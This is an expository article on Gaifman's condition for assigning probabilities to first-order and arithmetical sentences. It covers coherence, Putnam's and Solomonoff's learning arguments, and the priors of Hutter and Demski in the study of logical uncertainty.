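# Gaifman's conditions for probabilities on logical sentences and their use in the study of logical uncertainty

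## Gaifman's conditions and what his 1964 paper proves

Gaifman's conditions are rules for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Haim Gaifman (1964) worked them out in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* for first-order languages, the standard languages of modern logic, which can express "everything is F" and "something is F". Most of the rules only require probabilities to be consistent with logic. Another, now named after Gaifman, relates the probability of a general statement to the probabilities of its instances. Philosophers have used the rules to study inductive reasoning. The rules also matter for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a known program.

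Textbook probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which it treats as sets of possible outcomes. But people always describe events in some language, and Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, assign probabilities to the descriptions. This changes little for simple descriptions, since "and", "or" and "not" correspond to intersection, union and complement. Rudolf Carnap, who began the programme of putting probabilities on formal sentences, used a language with names and simple predicates but no quantifiers. A sentence that uses "every" to cover infinitely many objects is not a finite combination of sentences about single objects, so the usual rules for combining probabilities do not settle its probability, and a further choice is needed.

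### The logical vocabulary

A first-order language has variables, the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and predicates, function symbols and names. A sentence is a formula with no free variables (variables not bound by a quantifier), such as "∀x H(x)". The formula "H(x)" is not a sentence because it has no truth value until x stands for something.

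A model consists of a domain of objects and an interpretation of the symbols, and it makes every sentence true or false. If H means "lands heads" and the names 0, 1, 2, … stand for tosses of a coin, each infinite record of heads and tails is a model. A model may also contain objects that the language has no names for, and much of what follows depends on these unnamed objects. A theory is a set of sentences, usually the consequences of some axioms. It is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation.

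Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms are basic rules such as x + 0 = x, together with the principle of induction. Its language has a numeral for each natural number, starting with 0, S0 ("the successor of 0") and SS0. The natural numbers form the standard model, in which every object has a numeral. Other models of PA also contain elements that no numeral names.

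Logicians usually sort arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) does the same. The part after the leading quantifiers contains only quantifiers with a fixed bound, so a computer can check it by a finite search.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. |
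| Σ1 | there exists | Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. |
| Π2 | for all, there exists | Above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. |
| Σ2 | there exists, for all | There is a number above which no two primes differ by 2. |

### What coherence settles

A coherent probability is a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 that obeys these rules:

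- If φ is a theorem, P(φ) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, P(φ) = P(ψ).
- If φ and ψ are incompatible, P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

When there is a background theory such as PA, a "theorem" is a sentence provable from that theory, and sentences are "equivalent" or "incompatible" when the theory proves that they are. It follows that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ.

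Even without quantifiers, the rules do not fix the probability of a conjunction given the probabilities of the two sentences in it. Hosni and Landes (2023) give an example in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*. Suppose θ and ¬θ both have probability 1/2. Then "θ and θ" has probability 1/2, but "θ and not θ" has probability 0. In general, if two sentences have probabilities x and y, the probability of their conjunction lies between max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y).

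Quantified sentences are in a similar position. "Everything is F" implies each finite conjunction of its instances, so coherence requires

P(∀x F(x)) ≤ P(F(a₀) ∧ F(a₁) ∧ … ∧ F(aₙ)) for every n.

If F is a simple predicate with no axioms about it, the probabilities of its instances put no further constraint on the universal sentence, which can have any probability from 0 up to the limit of the right-hand side.

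### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman's extra condition closes this gap by choosing the top of the range. For "there exists" it reads

P(∃x F(x)) = sup P(F(a₁) ∨ … ∨ F(aₙ)),

where the supremum, the least upper bound, runs over all finite lists of names. If one can list the names as a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the version for "for all" is

P(∀x F(x)) = lim P(F(a₀) ∧ … ∧ F(aₙ)) as n grows.

The two forms are equivalent because "everything is F" is the negation of "something is not F". The limit exists because the probabilities of the conjunctions never rise as the conjunctions get longer. The condition applies to every formula F, including those that contain quantifiers. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives a counterpart for higher-order logic, which allows quantifiers over functions. In that version, the probability that two functions are equal is the greatest lower bound (infimum)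 of the probabilities that they agree on finite sets of named arguments.

Independent tosses of a fair coin are the simplest example. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 0, so "all tosses land heads" gets probability 0. This result depends on the tosses being independent. If instead there is an even chance that the coin has two heads, the probability of n heads is 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ/2, and the same sentence gets probability 1/2.

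In the fair-coin case, coherence alone forces P(∀x H(x)) to be 0, since it must be at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n. The Gaifman condition is needed in a second example, where a fair coin is tossed for every ordered pair of objects to decide whether the first is linked to the second. The sentence in question is "for any two objects, there is a third to which both are linked". For particular objects a and b, each candidate fails with probability 3/4, so n candidates all fail with probability (3/4)ⁿ. Since this tends to 0, coherence gives "a and b are both linked to something" probability 1. Every finite conjunction of such statements also has probability 1. But coherence only implies that the full sentence has probability at most 1, while the Gaifman condition makes it exactly 1.

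In random structures of this kind, every sentence that mentions no particular object has probability 0 or 1, and the sentences with probability 1 form a complete theory, which Gaifman introduced. In *Probabilities on Finite Models*, Fagin (1976) considered the fraction of all structures on the objects 1 to n in which a given sentence is true. He showed that as n grows, this fraction always tends to 0 or 1, geometrically fast, and that it tends to 1 exactly when the sentence follows from Gaifman's theory.

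### Why the quantifier-free values are enough

The method in these examples works in general. By the extension theorem, any coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences without quantifiers extends to all sentences in exactly one way that satisfies the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir prove this in a setting where every possible world has the natural numbers as its domain and the same arithmetic, and worlds differ only in "empirical" predicates such as H.

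The proof of uniqueness rewrites each sentence with all its quantifiers at the front, then uses induction on the number of quantifier blocks. The probability of ∃x F(x) is the supremum of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions F(a₁) ∨ … ∨ F(aₙ). If F has no quantifiers, those probabilities are already given. If F(x) begins with "for all", each disjunction is equivalent to a sentence with the same quantifier pattern as F, so the previous step has already fixed its probability, and the supremum is fixed too.

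Proving that the extension exists takes some measure theory. Each quantifier-free sentence corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and the given values define a finitely additive measure on these sets. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends this to a countably additive measure on a much larger family of sets, provided that no shrinking sequence of the original sets has an empty intersection while its measures stay above some positive number. No such sequence exists when the empirical symbols are all predicates, because compactness then guarantees that if every finite part of a list of quantifier-free sentences is true in some world, the whole list is true in a single world. One can then define P(φ) as the measure of the set of worlds where φ is true. The objects are countable and all have names, so the set of worlds where "something is F" is true is a countable union of the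 sets for its instances, and countable additivity gives the Gaifman condition.

Function symbols need one more requirement. Suppose f(0) stands for an unknown number, and the initial assignment gives probability 0 to f(0) = 0, f(0) = 1, and so on for every number. Each finite part of this assignment is coherent. But f(0) has to be some number, so "there is a v such that f(0) = v" must have probability 1, while the Gaifman condition would give it 0. Gaifman and Snir therefore require that, for each argument n, finite sets can be chosen that contain f(n) with probability as close to 1 as one likes, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

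Gaifman and Snir describe Gaifman's original framework as allowing any set of objects as its domain. With uncountably many objects, the Gaifman condition and ordinary probability can disagree. For example, if a real number between 0 and 1 is chosen uniformly at random and H is true only of that number, then "Something is H" is true whatever the outcome, so ordinary measure theory gives it probability 1. But any finite list of named reals has probability 0 of containing the chosen number, so the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability 0. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that on uncountable domains their construction yields measures that do not arise in the usual way, and they leave it unclear how far these measures correspond to anything in statistics.

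### The unnamed exception

So far every object has had a name. Now take a predicate F, names a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and two worlds. World A contains only the named objects, and all of them are F. World B contains the same objects, again all F, plus one unnamed object that is not F. Give each world weight 1/2, and let P(φ) be the total weight of the worlds in which φ is true.

This P is coherent, because logic holds in both worlds. Every instance F(aₙ) has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. But "everything is F" is true only in world A, so it has probability 1/2 and the Gaifman condition fails.

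Adding a name e for the exception fixes this, where e refers to the extra object in world B and to a₀ in world A. Then P(F(e)) = 1/2, and every conjunction that includes F(e) has probability 1/2, so the limit now equals the probability of the universal sentence. The name is slightly odd, because e and a₀ are the same object with probability 1/2.

The same repair works for every coherent probability. Georgescu (2001) states this result as the "Gaifman completeness theorem" in *Some Model Theory for Probability Structures* and credits it to the 1964 paper. A probability structure consists of a set U of names, which includes the original ones, and a coherent probability u on the enlarged language that satisfies the Gaifman condition. It is a model of P if u and P agree wherever P is defined. By the theorem, every coherent probability has a model, just as every consistent theory has a model by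 the ordinary completeness theorem of logic.

One way to prove it is to add witnesses in rounds. For each formula F(x), add a new name c and the axiom "if something is F, then c is F". The new axioms prove no new sentences of the old language, since every model of the old language contains a suitable object for c to name. So P is still coherent as an assignment to part of the larger language.

The next step is to assign probabilities to the remaining sentences, using a theorem of Alfred Horn and Alfred Tarski. The permissible values for a sentence φ that has no probability yet are exactly those between the supremum of the probabilities of the sentences that imply it and the infimum of the probabilities of the sentences it implies. Once every sentence has a value, "something is F" has the same probability as F(c), so a single instance reaches the supremum that the Gaifman condition requires.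 The new names give rise to new formulas, which need witnesses of their own, so the process is repeated. After countably many rounds, the union of all the stages satisfies the condition for every formula. According to Georgescu, Gaifman's own proof already uses the union of a growing chain implicitly.

### Coherent probabilities as measures over theories

For every sentence φ of the language, a complete consistent theory contains either φ or its negation, but not both. One can think of a coherent probability as a probability distribution over such theories, with P(φ) equal to the probability assigned to the set of theories that contain φ.

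Each coherent P corresponds exactly to a probability measure over complete consistent theories. To see this, let each sentence correspond to the set of complete consistent theories that contain it. Theorems then correspond to the set of all such theories, equivalent sentences to the same set, and incompatible sentences to disjoint sets. The coherence rules are therefore equivalent to P being a finitely additive measure on these sets. The note *Some technical remarks on topological aspects of the paper* extends this to countable additivity. If a shrinking sequence of these sets has an empty intersection, one of the sets must be empty, by compactness again, so Carathéodory's theorem applies without further assumptions. Conversely, any probability measure over complete consistent theories yields a coherent P.

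For each formula F, the Gaifman condition requires P(∃x F(x)) to equal the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of the sentences F(a) as more names a are included. If the language is countable, the difference between these two quantities is the probability of the set of theories that contain ∃x F(x) and also ¬F(a) for every name a, so the condition gives this set probability 0. Since there are only countably many formulas F, P satisfies the condition exactly when, with probability 1, the true theory has a named witness for every existential sentence it contains.

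The condition does not follow from considering only worlds in which every object has a name. Mercier and colleagues argue that it does, but their proof relies on Gaifman and Snir's result that a probability on sentences determines a countably additive measure over worlds, and Gaifman and Snir prove this for functions that already satisfy the condition. For a counterexample, take a language with only H, equality and names for the tosses, and let world n be the record in which toss n is the only head. Set P(φ) to 1 if φ is true in world n for all large enough n, and to 0 otherwise. (A sentence names finitely many tosses, and once n is past them its truth value no longer changes.) Every world here contains only named tosses, and P obeys the coherence rules even if "theorem" means "true in all worlds of that kind". Still, "some toss lands heads" has probability 1 and every finite disjunction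 of its instances has probability 0. The sentences with probability 1 form a complete theory in which there is exactly one head and it is none of the named tosses.

### Scott and Krauss, and Amer's correction

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966), and the name "Gaifman's condition" comes from them. They moved to a logic that allows a single "and" or "or" to join countably many sentences. This logic is much more expressive. For example, it can state "the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2" as a countable combination of statements about finite runs of tosses, without any arithmetic in the language.

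A logic with infinite disjunctions can also express countable additivity, the requirement that the probability of an infinite disjunction be the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. An ordinary first-order language cannot express this because it has no infinite disjunctions. If the domain is countable and every object has a name, "something is F" is equivalent to "a₀ is F, or a₁ is F, or …", and the Gaifman condition becomes a case of countable additivity.

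Scott and Krauss's Lemma 7.1 implied that a finitely additive probability on the sentences of an ordinary, finitary logic is automatically countably additive. Amer (1985), in *Extension of relatively σ-additive probabilities on Boolean algebras of logic*, showed that this is false for some languages.

Every coherent probability gives a countably additive measure over complete theories, but countable additivity on the sentences themselves is a stronger condition. In the earlier example with the predicate F, the names a₀, a₁, a₂, … and no axioms, a sentence ψ that implies every F(aₙ) implies F(a) for some name a that does not occur in ψ, so by ordinary logic it also implies "everything is F". This makes "everything is F" the weakest sentence that implies all the instances, and countable additivity on sentences therefore requires its probability to be the limit of the probabilities of the finite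 conjunctions. The coherent probability with the unnamed exception violates this requirement, because it gives "everything is F" probability 1/2 while the limit is 1. In propositional logic with infinitely many letters, no probability is countably additive in this stronger sense, by another theorem of Horn and Tarski.

Amer also gave a replacement for the lemma that uses a relative notion of countable additivity, defined for a probability on a smaller algebra of sentences inside a larger one. For a wide family of first-order languages, a probability on the quantifier-free sentences extends to a countably additive probability on all sentences if it is countably additive relative to the algebra of all sentences. Under some further conditions, the extension is unique.

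## What the condition forces once the language contains arithmetic

Carnap worked from the bottom up. He chose probabilities for sentences without quantifiers, such as "the next raven is black", and the probabilities of general laws followed from those. Gaifman, in *Probability and Statistics*, a book of interviews, explains why this went badly. Suppose someone has examined s objects and found that s₁ of them are F. Carnap gave "the next object is F" the probability

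(s₁ + λw) / (s + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency s₁/s and a starting value w between 0 and 1, and a larger λ gives the starting value more weight. If w = 1/2 and λ = 2, the probability that the first n objects are all F is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This tends to 0 as n grows, so "everything is F" has probability 0, and no evidence can raise it. If the first million ravens observed are all black, the next is almost certain to be black, but "all ravens are black" still has probability 0.

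Every fixed positive λ gives the same result. Gaifman's remedy is to let λ shrink fast enough as s grows. He concludes that anyone who hopes to confirm general hypotheses has to consider them when choosing a prior, the probability assigned before seeing any evidence.

In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956), the philosopher Hilary Putnam took up the complaint that Carnap had defined degrees of confirmation only for very simple languages, while a formal version of empirical science would need much richer ones. Mercier and colleagues find two demands in Putnam's papers: the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. Scientific hypotheses need at least arithmetic, and the two demands conflict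 once the language contains it.

### Fixed arithmetic, varying facts

In Gaifman and Snir's framework, all worlds share the same arithmetic and differ only in empirical facts. The Gaifman condition is one of the axioms. The language can express the hypothesis that a record of tosses follows a certain program or is random in one of several precise senses. With some coding, it can also describe sequences of real numbers and continuous paths through space.

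A reasoner in this framework learns by conditioning, which means replacing P(ψ) with P(ψ | E) = P(ψ ∧ E)/P(E) when the evidence is E. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that one can test, such that any two worlds disagree about at least one of them. The outcomes of single tosses will do if H is the only empirical symbol. Gaifman and Snir prove two results:

- **Convergence to the truth.** For every hypothesis ψ, with probability 1, the probability of ψ given the first n test results tends to 1 if ψ is true and to 0 if ψ is false.
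- **Merging of opinions.** Suppose arithmetical formulas can define two priors, and the priors give probability 0 to the same sentences. Then, with probability 1, the largest disagreement between them about any hypothesis tends to 0.

The first result holds because a reasoner's expected future probability for ψ equals the current one. A bounded quantity with this property, called a martingale, converges with probability 1. Since the tests together identify the world, the limit must be the truth value of ψ. The second result can hold even if no one's forecasts converge. If heads and tails alternate, two reasoners may keep switching between near-certainty of heads and near-certainty of tails on the next toss, but they will switch at the same time.

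For the earlier coin, which has an even chance of being two-headed, the probability of "All tosses land heads" starts at 1/2 and rises to about 0.999 after ten heads in a row. The Gaifman condition supplies the countable additivity that the proofs use. In the earlier example with the unnamed exception, where the condition fails, every instance of "everything is F" already has probability 1, so observing instances changes nothing and the general statement stays at 1/2.

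Gaifman and Snir call these results an "inner justification" and say that the results do not justify any particular prior. In the theorem, "with probability 1" means according to the prior itself. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives "all tosses land heads" probability 0. If the coin never lands tails, this person will still give heads probability 1/2 on every toss. This is consistent with the theorem, because the prior gives that sequence of tosses probability 0. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

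### The collapse into arithmetical truth

Gaifman and Snir give every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start, because it is true in all their worlds. The Gaifman condition rules out uncertainty about arithmetic even if we assume only that the axioms of PA have probability 1. If P is coherent, gives these axioms probability 1 and satisfies the condition for the numerals, then P(φ) = 1 for every arithmetical sentence φ that is true in the standard model, and P(φ) = 0 for every one that is false.

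Mercier and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of quantifiers at the front of the sentence.

1. **No quantifiers in front.** PA proves the sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Coherence then gives it probability 1 or 0 accordingly.
2. **A true sentence ∃x φ(x).** Some number k makes φ(k) true. This instance has one quantifier fewer, so P(φ(k)) = 1 by the previous stage. Since φ(k) implies ∃x φ(x), the latter also has probability 1.
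3. **A false sentence ∃x φ(x).** Every instance φ(k) is false and has probability 0 by the previous stage. A finite disjunction of instances has at most the sum of their probabilities, which is 0. The Gaifman condition makes P(∃x φ(x)) the supremum of these zeros, so it is 0.
4. **A sentence ∀x φ(x).** This is the negation of ∃x ¬φ(x), which steps 2 and 3 cover, and P(¬ψ) = 1 − P(ψ).

(Mercier and colleagues' Theorem 3 misprints the additivity rule, with the product of P(φ) and P(ψ) in place of their sum. Their induction also starts from Σ1 sentences, on the ground that PA proves all the true ones. But PA does not refute all the false ones, so that case already needs the condition.)

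Only step 3 uses the Gaifman condition. The sentence Con(PA), "no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA", shows how much the condition adds. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA also does not refute Con(PA), because Con(PA) is true in the standard model. Coherence therefore allows Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1. But PA proves of each particular number that the number does not code such a proof, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and the condition gives Con(PA) probability 1.

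The result also depends on the numerals being the only names. By the Gaifman completeness theorem, a coherent P that gives Con(PA) probability 1/2 can be extended to satisfy the condition by adding names. Some of the new names then refer, with positive probability, to elements that no numeral names. With numerals alone, the set of all arithmetical truths is the only complete theory extending PA that is compatible with the condition, and P gives it probability 1.

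### Why no formula can define such a probability

Logicians give each sentence a code number, which turns a function on sentences into a function on numbers that an arithmetical formula might define. Because P(φ) is a real number, a formula defines P if it picks out rational approximations to P(φ), to any desired accuracy, for every sentence φ.

Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. Suppose an arithmetical formula True(x) held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence λ equivalent to "True does not hold of the code number of λ". Then λ is true if and only if it is not true, which is impossible.

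No formula can define a probability P of the kind in the previous section. Such a formula would give an approximation to P(φ) with an error of at most 1/4. The approximation would be at least 3/4 if φ is true and at most 1/4 if φ is false, so "the approximation exceeds 1/2" would define truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

Arithmetical formulas can define everything that programs compute, so no program can compute such a P. These formulas can also define everything limit computable, which means everything a program can approach through successive guesses that converge to the right value, with no signal of how close they are. So P is not limit computable either.

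### The price of an open mind

Gaifman and Snir knew this and measured the complexity of a prior only by its values on elementary sentences, which are combinations of basic empirical statements such as "toss 7 lands heads and toss 9 does not". These values determine all the others, by a version of the extension theorem. By this measure the fair-coin prior is computable, although no formula defines its values on all sentences.

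Definable functions come in levels. A program can compute a level 1 function to any desired accuracy. Level 2 functions are the limit computable ones. A program could compute a level n + 1 function if it could look up the truth value of every arithmetical Σn sentence, meaning one that starts with "there exists" and has n alternating blocks of quantifiers. If a prior is at level 1 on elementary sentences, its values on Σn sentences are at level n + 1, and never lower. The probabilities of Σ1 sentences are therefore limit computable, but those of Σ2 sentences are not.

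A prior is dogmatic about a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in some world but has probability 0. No evidence with positive prior probability can then raise the probability of the hypothesis. Every definable prior is dogmatic about something. One example is the hypothesis T, expressible in the language, that for every n, toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of an arithmetical truth. If T had positive probability, "T, and toss n lands heads" would have positive probability exactly when n codes a truth. The definition of the prior would then yield a definition of arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem.

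That is a strange hypothesis, but simpler ones cause trouble too. In 1963, Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to learn any computable pattern, meaning that the probability it gives the next case eventually stays above 1/2. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out the proof that no probability function can do both. The proof uses a computable prior to construct a sequence of coin tosses. Toss 0 is tails if the prior gives heads a probability above 1/2, and heads otherwise. Each later toss is chosen by the same rule, after conditioning the prior on the earlier outcomes. The resulting pattern is computable, but the prior never gives its next outcome a probability above 1/2.

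Gaifman and Snir turn this into a result about general hypotheses. A program working with approximations cannot always tell whether a probability exceeds exactly 1/2, so they allow a small margin. With a margin of 1/4, the first m outcomes match the pattern with probability at most (3/4)^m, and the hypothesis that all of them do has probability 0. The construction works at every level, and it leads to a trade-off between dogmatism and complexity:

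- For every prior at level n, another prior at level n gives probability 1 to some Πn sentence that the first gives probability 0. (Πn sentences are like Σn sentences but start with "for all".)
- The average of these two priors is also at level n. It gives positive probability to everything the first one did and to the new hypothesis as well, so no prior at level n is the least dogmatic.
- Some prior at level n + 1 gives positive probability to every sentence that any prior at level n does. To build it, list all the level-n priors and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The list itself is at level n + 1, which is why the mixture is too.

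Given any computable list of computable patterns, some computable prior still gives every pattern on the list positive probability. If the only empirical symbols are predicates, some limit computable prior gives positive probability to every Π1 sentence that is true in some world, but no computable prior does.

Carnap replied to Putnam that science has no need of such patterns. Putnam's example was a law that picks out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. He would consider only laws on which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Gaifman has an example that is harder to dismiss. A long run of coin tosses looks random, and everyone concludes that the coin has a bias between 0.55 and 0.6. Then someone claims that a chip in the coin follows a certain algorithm, and the next 50 tosses match the algorithm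 exactly. Most people would switch to the algorithm at once, but their original prior covered only different biases, so conditioning could never have led them to it. In *Formal Philosophy*, Gaifman concludes that Bayesian methods are limited and that reasoners must sometimes jump to a conclusion without conditioning.

Independently of Putnam, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting sequences, which Leonid Levin later made mathematically rigorous. The resulting measure learns every computable pattern. It escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable; a program can only approximate its values from below. Sterkenburg objects that prediction uses conditional probabilities, and that the diagonal argument applies to those too. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also finds that the approach fails to provide a universal predictor.

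### Provability in place of truth

Mercier and colleagues object that measuring complexity on elementary sentences leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for using a rich language. Elementary sentences contain only numerals from arithmetic. The objection goes too far as a criticism of Gaifman and Snir's theory of empirical learning, since the probabilities of elementary sentences do fix the probability of "every prime-numbered toss lands heads". But it does hold for computing probabilities, because in general no program can work out the values that the prior fixes. It also holds for uncertainty about arithmetic itself, which the framework cannot represent.

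They add that dropping the Gaifman condition would not help as long as all worlds share a domain of named objects. Their general argument fails for empirical predicates, as the earlier example with a single head showed, but they are right about arithmetic. If all worlds contain only the standard numbers and "theorem" means "true in all worlds", every arithmetical truth has probability 1 with or without the condition.

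Mercier and colleagues therefore drop both the condition and the shared domain, and require only coherence with PA as the background theory. Limit computable priors of this kind exist. One construction starts with the theorems of PA and goes through a list of all sentences, adding each sentence if it is consistent with those already included and adding its negation otherwise. This produces a complete consistent theory, and the prior assigns probability 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences.

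No program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is consistent with PA. But a program can guess that a sentence is consistent and withdraw the guess if it finds a contradiction. Once the guesses about earlier sentences have settled, the guess about the next sentence changes at most once more, so every guess eventually settles.

Conditioning does not change a prior that takes only the values 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues get more interesting priors by starting the construction from different empirical facts and averaging the results. In arithmetic, we can similarly average two theories, one built from PA and Con(PA) and the other from PA and the negation of Con(PA). With weight 1/2 on each, this gives a limit computable prior that assigns Con(PA) probability 1/2. The prior assigns probability 1 to every instance of Con(PA), so it violates the Gaifman condition in the same way as the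 unnamed exception did. In any model of the second theory, the "number" that codes a proof of a contradiction is an element that no numeral names.

Computable priors do not exist even under these weaker rules. If P were computable, a program could go through the sentences in order and, for each φ, compute better and better approximations until it found that either φ or ¬φ had positive probability together with everything chosen so far. At least one of them must, so the search always ends. The program would add that one and continue. Its choices would form a complete consistent theory that extends PA, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Requiring only approximations from below does not help. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), approximating P(¬φ) from below also approximates P(φ) from above, and the two approximations together would make P computable.

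Mercier and colleagues consider limit computable priors as useless in practice as undefinable ones, because no one knows at any finite stage how far off the current guess is. They note that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but usually with some guarantee about the rate of convergence. Their judgement of limit computable priors goes further than their theorems, which concern the limit and leave open how good the guesses can be along the way. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities for mathematical sentences are computable at every stage but coherent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring less than coherence. For example, a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" would have to be certain of B, but would not have to know every theorem in advance.

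## Learning universal statements: the priors of Hutter and Demski and a limit on both

The Gaifman condition puts probabilities in arithmetic beyond the reach of any program, but without it a reasoner cannot fully learn general laws from examples. Let Eₙ be the evidence F(a₀) ∧ … ∧ F(aₙ). "Everything is F" implies Eₙ, so the probability that both hold is just the probability that everything is F. Conditioning on Eₙ therefore gives

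P(∀x F(x) | Eₙ) = P(∀x F(x)) / P(Eₙ).

As n grows, the numerator stays fixed and the denominator never increases, so the denominator approaches a limit L that is at least P(∀x F(x)). The probability of the law after the evidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when P(∀x F(x)) is positive and equal to L. This equality is the Gaifman condition for F.

If a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, the law "all tosses land heads" has prior probability 1/2, and ten heads in a row have probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1024. Since the law implies the ten heads, its probability after they are observed is the first number divided by the second, which is 1024/1025. If the prior contains only the fair coin, the law starts at probability 0 and stays there however many heads are observed.

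A positive prior on a universal statement is not enough to learn it from its instances if Gaifman's condition fails. Suppose three possibilities have probability 1/3 each: everything is F; every named object is F but one unnamed object is not; or a fair coin decides for each named object whether it is F. Observing more instances of F pushes the probability of the third possibility towards 0 but leaves the first two equally probable. The probability that everything is F therefore rises from 1/3 towards a limit of 1/2.

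### Hutter's prior

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and three colleagues ask what probability a sentence should get when some other sentences already have probabilities. They want a consistent method of inference that agrees with the given probabilities and reduces to ordinary deduction when those are all 0 or 1. They also want it to allow Bayesian induction, learning in the limit and the confirmation of universal statements.

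The last demand rules out a prior that looks neutral, in which each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This is the fair-coin prior again, and under it no number of observed black ravens changes the probability that the next one is black. Hutter and colleagues found no simple rule for quantifier-free sentences that would let evidence confirm every universal hypothesis. They conclude that the prior has to include general statements from the start, even for someone who only wants to predict the colour of the next raven.

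How much should go in? The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Turned around, this means that anything possible needs a positive probability. There are two versions, depending on what counts as possible:

- **The strong Cournot condition** gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model.
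- **The weak Cournot condition** gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some *separating* model. In first-order terms, this is a model where every true sentence "something is F" has a named witness.

Hutter and colleagues prove that a coherent probability can confirm every universal statement that has a separating model if and only if the probability satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the weak Cournot condition. A probability confirms a statement if the value it assigns to the statement tends to 1 as more of the statement's instances are observed.

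They also show that such probabilities exist whenever the language is countable. To construct one, we can list all the sentences that have a separating model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …, pick one separating model for each, and give the model for χᵢ the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1. We then define P(φ) as the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. The weak Cournot condition holds because P(χᵢ) is at least the weight of the model chosen for χᵢ. The Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model has named witnesses.

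This proves that such priors exist but gives no usable procedure, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list or which are true in a chosen model. The order of the list and the choice of models are also arbitrary, and both affect the probabilities after any finite amount of evidence. Hutter and colleagues recommend these priors "at least asymptotically" and leave finding good approximations as an open problem.

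Which elements the language can name also affects learning. Suppose that in some model B is true of every standard number 0, 1, 2, … but false of one extra element, which no numeral names. If the language gains an operator that means "the one thing such that", the phrase "the one thing that is not B" names the exception. The model becomes separating for numbers, so the weak Cournot condition covers sentences that are true in it. But someone who checks B for 0, 1, 2, … never checks the exception, so belief in "every number is B" need not tend to 1. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic for this reason.

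### Being open to the inconsistency of arithmetic

The strong Cournot condition can conflict with Gaifman's. In a language whose only name is a, the sentence "a is F, but something is not F" is true in some models, all of which contain an unnamed object, so the strong condition requires it to have positive probability. The Gaifman condition requires it to have probability 0, because its only named instance, "a is F and a is not F", is a contradiction.

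The conflict also arises in arithmetic. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute "PA is inconsistent", the negation of Con(PA), so this sentence is true in some model of PA, and so the strong condition gives it a positive probability. But PA proves every instance of Con(PA), so the Gaifman condition gives Con(PA) probability 1 and its negation probability 0.

The weak condition avoids the conflict. It does not require "PA is inconsistent" to have positive probability, because in any model where that sentence is true, the element that codes the proof of a contradiction has no numeral. Hutter's prior can therefore satisfy both of its conditions, but it must then assign probability 1, given PA, to every arithmetical truth, including those that PA cannot prove.

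### Demski's prior

Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, made the opposite trade-off. He wanted a counterpart in logic of Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences. Solomonoff's method could be applied directly by numbering all sentences and letting the nth bit of a sequence record whether sentence n is true, but it would ignore the logical relations between the sentences, so after learning A it would still give some probability to "not A".

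Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds theories at random instead:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ. For arithmetic, the process can start with the axioms of PA already kept.

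With probability 1, each run produces a complete consistent theory, so P is a probability distribution over complete theories and is therefore coherent. As long as neither φ nor ¬φ has been ruled out, each draw has a fixed positive chance of being one of them, so the process eventually draws one. Once it keeps one, it can never keep the other. A theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process eventually keeps every theorem.

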